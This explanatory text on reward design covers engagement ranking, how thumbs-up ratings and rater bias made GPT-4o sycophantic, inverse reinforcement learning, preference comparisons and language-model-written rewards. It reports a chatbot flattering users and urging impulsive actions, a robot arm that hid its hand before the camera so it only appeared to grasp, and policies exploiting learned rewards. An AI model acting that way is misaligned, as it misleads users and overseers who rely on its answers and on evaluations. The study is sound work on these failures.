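| People who click | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Total minutes watched | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| People glad they watched | 1 | 4 | 1 |

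Ranking videos by clicks puts the one with the misleading title first, although most people leave within a minute or so. Ranking by watch time correctly puts it last, but places the quarrel above the lesson, even though the people who watched the quarrel to the end may regret it.

In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", giving extra weight to responses such as comments. This was sensible because people value talking to their friends more than scrolling past strangers, but people also comment when they are angry. With invented weights of 1 for a like and 10 for a comment, a holiday photo with 50 likes and 2 comments scores 70, while an insulting political post with 10 likes and 20 comments scores 210.

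Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, ran a preregistered comparison of the posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking and those users would have seen in reverse chronological order. The ranking showed people more emotional posts and more posts hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political posts the ranking had chosen.

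The last finding is the strongest evidence against using engagement as a reward. Users did not report preferring the angry posts, which weakens the argument that a service should show them because people enjoy them. But the finding covers political posts, where an insult can hold someone's attention because it is unpleasant. Engagement may be a better guide to cooking videos, since a viewer who finds a recipe useless has little reason to keep watching.

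Milli and colleagues also examined ranking the service's posts by what users say they want. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it might also have shown people more posts that agreed with views they already held, since people may give high ratings to whatever agrees with them. They conclude that a ranking should balance engagement against stated preferences.

### A chatbot trained on thumbs-up

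That weakness matters more for a chatbot, which can write a new answer to suit each user. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of good answers. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

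OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later said that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

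A weighted sum shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings have a weight of w and the main reward has 1 − w, the frank answer leads by

0.2(1 − w) − 0.3w = 0.2 − 0.5w

The flattering answer outscores the frank one once w exceeds 0.4. At a weight of 0.3, a developer would see the benefits of the ratings, and the frank answer would still rank first. A later change that slightly reduced the main reward's share could put the flattering answer first.

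The tests before release didn't stop the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the standard evaluations missed the problem, and that the company had asked testers to look at tone and style without mentioning sycophancy. Some testers did find that the model seemed slightly "off", but the company released it because real users rated it well in trials against the old version. Those trials were unlikely to expose the fault because they relied on users' immediate approval, as the new reward did. The testers' unease, though vague, was better evidence because it didn't depend on that approval.

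A thumbs-up also comes too early to measure many outcomes. Someone who asks whether to leave a job can rate the answer at once but won't know for months whether the advice was good.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Removing the thumbs-up signal wouldn't remove sycophancy, because developers also train models on the judgements of paid raters, who pick the better of two answers. Sharma and others examined existing collections of these comparisons and, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

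Shapira and colleagues (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that most evidence of this kind is observational. It doesn't show whether the reward, the training algorithm or the two together cause the increase. They therefore worked out mathematically how a bias in the comparisons passes into the reward and from there into the policy. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* summarises the result, the direction of the change depends on a covariance, measured on the model's answers before training, between agreeing with the user and earning a high reward. If an answer either agrees or doesn't, and a share p of answers agree, this covariance is

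p(1 − p) × (average reward when agreeing − average reward when not agreeing)

The first part is positive unless all answers are alike, so mild training increases agreement exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the others. The same rule about averages predicted which drawer the robot would open.

A small bias in ratings can have a large effect. Suppose a model goes along with the false claim in 30% of its answers to questions that contain one, and raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time when the two answers are otherwise equally good. Under the standard comparison model, which the next section covers, agreement then earns an extra reward of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The table applies the formula used for the drawers, where a smaller β means stronger training.

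| Strength of training | Share of answers that agree with the false claim |
|---|---|
| Before training | 30% |
| β = 0.5 | 39% |
| β = 0.1 | 76% |
| β = 0.05 | 96% |

The raters in this example only slightly prefer flattery, but strong training on their ratings produces a model that flatters users in almost every answer.

Mild training can also make the model agree less often, even though raters still like agreement for its own sake. Suppose answers that accept a false claim tend to contain other mistakes, which lower their reward by 0.3 on average. Agreeing answers then receive 0.1 less reward overall. Longer training could reverse the effect by producing answers that accept the claim but avoid the other mistakes, since those would receive more reward than a correction.

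*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues, more pessimistically, that sycophancy is built into any training based on choosing the better answer, because a single choice can't separate "better" from "more agreeable". It also argues that no amount of preference data can fix this. That seems too strong, because whether agreeing answers get a higher average reward depends on the answers and the raters. More data of the same kind would reproduce the bias, but a developer could collect different data, for instance from raters who know which claims are false.

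As an alternative, the paper proposes training a model on what it must not do. A rule against endorsing false claims is clear enough, and it would add a kind of criterion that was scarce in the medical rubrics of Mahmoud and colleagues. But someone has to detect violations, which is easy when a user gets a sum wrong and much harder when a user describes a bad business plan and asks for encouragement.

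Other researchers have tried adding artificial examples to the training data, retraining models specifically against sycophancy, and adding penalties that limit how far training can change a model. Shapira and colleagues observe that these methods mostly aim to reduce sycophancy without explaining what amplifies it. OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them adjust the chatbot's personality. Measuring long-term satisfaction should reveal some bad advice that a thumbs-up misses. But satisfaction could still be high among people who have come to depend on a chatbot that always agrees with them, and users who can adjust the personality may choose a flattering one.

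Developers can also measure the covariance before training. They can collect a few hundred of the model's answers to questions that contain a known falsehood, then compare the average reward of the answers that accept the falsehood with that of the answers that don't. If the answers that accept it score higher, developers should expect training to produce more of them, even if the reward agrees well with users' ratings on other questions.

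## Taking the reward from human data or from a language model

Ratings and smiles are easy to collect, but people can give a designer more informative data by doing the task themselves, choosing the better of two recordings, or writing a rough reward for a program to interpret. A language model can also write the reward formula.

### Demonstrations

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program uses recordings of someone doing a task well to infer the reward that person seems to be maximising. The designer supplies the recordings, a list of attributes that might matter, and a model of how people choose. One common model makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to exp(return), which assumes that people usually pick good trajectories and sometimes slightly worse ones. The program then searches for the attribute weights that make the recorded trajectories most likely.

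Many weights can fit the same behaviour. Suppose a driver can reach the station in 20 minutes by the main road, or in 17 minutes by a shortcut with 2 kilometres of residential streets, and takes the main road in every recording. If the reward subtracts *a* for each minute and *b* for each residential kilometre, the main road returns −20a and the shortcut returns −17a − 2b. The main road is better whenever b is more than 1.5a, so b = 2a and b = 5a both fit the recordings. Then roadworks add six minutes to the main road, which is now better only if b is more than 4.5a. A taxi that learned b = 2a takes the shortcut, and one that learned b = 5a stays on the main road. The recordings can't show which route the driver would take.

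Occasional exceptions to the driver's usual choice help only a little in determining the weights. If the driver takes the main road nine times in ten, the exponential model gives 2b − 3a = ln 9, or about 2.2. The weights a = 0.1 and b = 1.25 satisfy this, and so do a = 1 and b = 2.6. With the roadworks, the model predicts that the driver takes the main road 83% of the time under the first pair of weights and 2% under the second.

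Recordings from days with roadworks would separate these two pairs, but other ambiguities would remain. A reward of zero everywhere makes every route equally good, so it is consistent with any behaviour. The driver may also dislike the shortcut because of its speed bumps. If speed bumps aren't on the designer's list, the program will attribute the choice to the residential streets, and the taxi will avoid quiet streets that have no bumps. So the designer still has to find the right attributes.

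The term "inverse reinforcement learning" is sometimes used loosely. Jiang, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *IRL-VLA*, apply it to their driving reward model, but they trained the model to predict eight of the NAVSIM benchmark's scores and combined the predictions using the benchmark's weights. This avoids running a slow simulator during training, but the reward still comes from a formula that the benchmark's designers wrote.

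### Comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then trained a network to predict a reward for each step, using this formula to connect the rewards to the choices:

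P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)]

R_A and R_B are the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips. If R_A is 1.1 higher than R_B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 75% of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as likely as possible. Meanwhile, a policy trains on the predicted rewards and produces new clips for people to compare.

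The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two clips' summed rewards, so adding a constant such as 1 to the reward for every step changes no prediction when the clips are equally long. The added constant is harmless in episodes of fixed length. But if a crash ends the episode, a large enough positive constant makes avoiding a crash outweigh everything else, and a negative enough one makes it best to crash at once. Christiano and colleagues removed such early endings from their tasks, though their reason was that the endings would have given the policy hints about the goal.

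With 700 human comparisons per task, the policies nearly matched ones trained on the true reward in most of the simulated robot tasks. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's blog post about the project, reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which produced a much less elegant backflip.

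The comparisons have to continue throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, a policy for the video game *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly. Nobody had judged such volleys because the early clips contained none.

Continued comparisons don't help if the clips mislead the people who judge them. In one task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People approved of these clips, and training reinforced the behaviour. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. A second camera might also have worked, but someone has to notice the problem before either remedy can be applied.

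The reward network correctly predicted what people would choose, so it was not at fault here. Comparisons specify what looks better to the people asked, given what they can see. A two-second clip of the taxi won't show them that the bus behind it is late. Chatbots can become sycophantic for the same reason, when raters can't check an answer.

### A written reward as evidence

A designer who has already written a reward can let the robot treat it as a clue. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that a designer tests a reward in certain environments and tends to choose one that leads to good behaviour there. In their model,

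P(written reward | true weights w) ∝ exp(β × w · φ)

φ lists how much of each attribute the robot accumulates in the test environment when it follows the written reward, and β describes how skilled the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every possible set of true weights.

Their example is a robot that has to reach a target across grass and dirt. Suppose its designer, Alice, subtracts 1 point for each dirt square and 3 for each grass square. She sets no penalty for lava because her test maps have none. On a new map, the direct route crosses five dirt squares and one lava square, and a detour crosses ten dirt squares. The written reward gives −5 for the direct route and −10 for the detour, so a robot that takes it literally drives into the lava.

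Suppose the robot starts by treating three possible true values for a lava square, +10, 0 and −10, as equally likely. No route on Alice's maps crossed lava, so the entry for lava in φ is zero, and multiplying it by any of the three values gives zero. Her choice of reward is equally likely under all three, so each keeps its probability of one third. The robot learns much more about grass, because her maps contained it.

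The direct route is therefore worth 5, −5 or −15, while the detour is worth −10 in every case. The direct route averages −5, so a robot that maximises the average still drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour, because its worst case is −10 and the direct route's is −15.

The robot would also avoid a pot of gold if Alice's maps had no gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect robots will need to ask the designer about unfamiliar things. A taxi would encounter something new on nearly every street, so one that always planned for the worst case might hardly move.

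In small grid worlds, the method reliably kept the robot off lava when the sensors identified each type of terrain. It also helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because it then had to infer weights for the raw readings from routes planned on the sorted map. The method can't recover a true reward that isn't among the possibilities it considers, so it too depends on the designer's choice of attributes.

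Later work reduced the designer's effort. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and a program infers a common reward from them. The search by He and Dragan for revealing road situations uses the same model of the designer.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Human data can also supply what a short written reward leaves out. Cornelisse and colleagues gave simulated cars only +1 for reaching their goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, recorded in 200 nine-second clips. They then trained a new policy by self-play, subtracting a penalty from its reward whenever its choices differed from the imitator's. GigaFlow had used nine reward terms to get careful driving without human data.

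In 10,000 new scenes with replayed human traffic, the half hour of human driving reduced the rate of collisions caused by the tested car from 2.1% to 0.7%. The cars also drove less hurriedly, reaching their goals in 6.4 seconds on average instead of 3.8. But they left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes compared with 0.6% without human data.

The researchers also varied the number of road scenes used for self-play. The table shows how often the tested car caused a collision in the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths.

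| Scenes used in self-play | No human data | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% | 24.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.8% |

The variety of scenes mattered far more than the amount of human driving data. Three hours of data led to more collisions than 30 minutes at every number of scenes, and with 10 or 100 scenes the difference was 5 or 6 percentage points. Cornelisse and colleagues don't explain why. Thirty hours of data gave the lowest collision rate, 2.1%, but only with 50,000 scenes. A standard score for resemblance to human driving rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with the first 30 minutes of data and did not improve with more.

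A model that relied mainly on imitation, trained on 52 days of driving, drove more like people, with a score of 0.755, but caused more than twice as many collisions as the policy with 30 minutes of data. So human data worked best here as a supplement to a written penalty for collisions.

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, combined self-play with a much larger model of human driving. Their policy received extra reward for actions to which the model gave a high probability, and a penalty if its overall mix of actions differed from the model's. The likelihood reward did little, because there are often several normal ways to drive and it favours only the most common. The penalty accounted for most of the gain in realism. With this penalty, they could remove the reward for reaching a goal without losing realism, but they kept the penalties for collisions and leaving the road.

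They also found a fault in the realism score that both projects used. The score measures how closely simulated driving resembles recorded drives, and some recordings contain sensor errors that make a car appear to hit something. A simulated car that repeats the apparent collision gets a higher score than one that avoids it. Using this score as a reward would therefore encourage crashes in those cases.

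*OHP-RL* (2026) divides the work similarly on a real robot arm. A yes-or-no reward defines success, and a person can take over the controls during training to guide the policy.

### Language models as authors

A language model can write a reward function as computer code in seconds. *Eureka* (2023) made this into a loop. The language model receives the simulator's code and a description of the task, and writes several candidate rewards. The system trains a policy on each candidate and scores it with a *fitness function*, which measures success at the task. It then gives the language model the best candidate and its results, and asks for improved versions. The final rewards outperformed ones written by human experts on 83% of the 29 simulated tasks. The loop was essential because the language models of 2023 often wrote code that failed to run or worked poorly at first. Current models write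 much better code.

But the loop can only select candidates by F, so somebody still has to supply F. Suppose F for the taxi is the share of rides that reach the station within 25 minutes. The language model might sensibly add a penalty for passing close to cyclists, although nobody asked for one. If the taxi then arrives on time on 90% of rides, compared with 94% without the penalty, the loop discards the better reward. A more capable language model doesn't solve this, because F still doesn't measure how close the taxi passes to cyclists.

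*Eureka* therefore automates reward shaping more than the choice of which outcomes to reward. This is useful because many tasks have a clear measure of success that is too sparse to learn from. The loop also automates the trial and error that Booth and colleagues studied, so its rewards may fit one learning algorithm and do poorly with another.

*Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to overtaking, merging and crossing junctions. One vision-language model plans the stages of training, others write a reward and choose the traffic conditions for each stage, and another reviews the results. A person can add new quantities for the rewards to use. The fitness function is the task success rate, so it has the same gap as the taxi's. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, the model supplies only the potential,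 so it can't change which policy is best.

A person can replace F by watching the policy and commenting on it. If the person says the robot moves too fast, the language model can add a penalty for speed above some limit. Like comparisons, this works for faults that the person notices.

A pretrained model can also score the behaviour directly. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *LORD*, found the goal "drive safely" too vague for this, because safe driving can look like almost anything. They instead compared each moment of driving with the sentence "a collision is happening" and gave more reward the less the two matched. This is easier to score, but the formula doesn't reward progress, so a parked car would receive a high reward.

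### Low error and a bad policy

Developers usually test a learned reward on held-out data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a given set of data covering every possible action, a small enough average error guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions for which a policy trained on the learned reward is very bad.

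Suppose the taxi can pass a cyclist with a wide gap, truly worth 1, or a narrow one, truly worth −10. Only one pass in 10,000 in the data is narrow. A reward model scores wide passes correctly but gives narrow ones 2, an error of 12. Its average error on the data is 12/10,000, or 0.0012, which looks excellent. But a taxi trained to maximize the model's score makes a narrow pass every time, because the model scores it higher, and gets a true reward of −10 instead of 1.

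The model can put the two passes in the wrong order only if its errors add up to at least 11, so an average error below 0.0011 would rule this out. If only one pass in a million were narrow, the average error would have to be below 0.000011. The rarer the worst behaviour is in the data, the smaller the average error must be, and the worst behaviour is usually very rare in data from human drivers.

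Fluri and colleagues also proved that similar failures can occur when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. A strong enough penalty keeps the taxi close to ordinary driving, but it also limits how much the taxi can improve. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes is a more direct remedy, because narrow passes stop being rare in the data once the taxi starts making them. On a real road, however, the taxi would endanger some cyclists before the new comparisons could correct it.

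### What a reader can check

The backflip shows the advantages of both approaches. The researchers' handwritten reward multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depends on the robot's height and movement. Anyone who reads the code can see that it has no separate term for landing upright. The people who compared clips could take the landing into account without defining it, and the robot learned to land on its foot. A learned reward is probably the better choice for qualities that people recognise easily but can't put into a formula.

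A written reward is easier to audit than a learned one. Knox and colleagues needed only arithmetic to find that two steps of driving could earn back a car's penalty for hitting a pedestrian. An engineer can correct that fault by changing one number. If a network had learned the same trade-off, finding it would have required recordings of collisions. Correcting it would have required new data and retraining, which might have changed other scores too. Reward code written by a language model is also easier to audit, as long as somebody reads it. But even a clear formula can depend on a network that few people can interpret, such as one that detects pedestrians in camera images.

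For the taxi, it makes sense to write the reward terms for outcomes that could injure someone by hand and learn the driving style from people. An inspector could then check the collision penalty and the smallest permitted gap to a cyclist directly. If the learned part was wrong about how gently passengers like the taxi to corner, the operator could correct it after some complaints.
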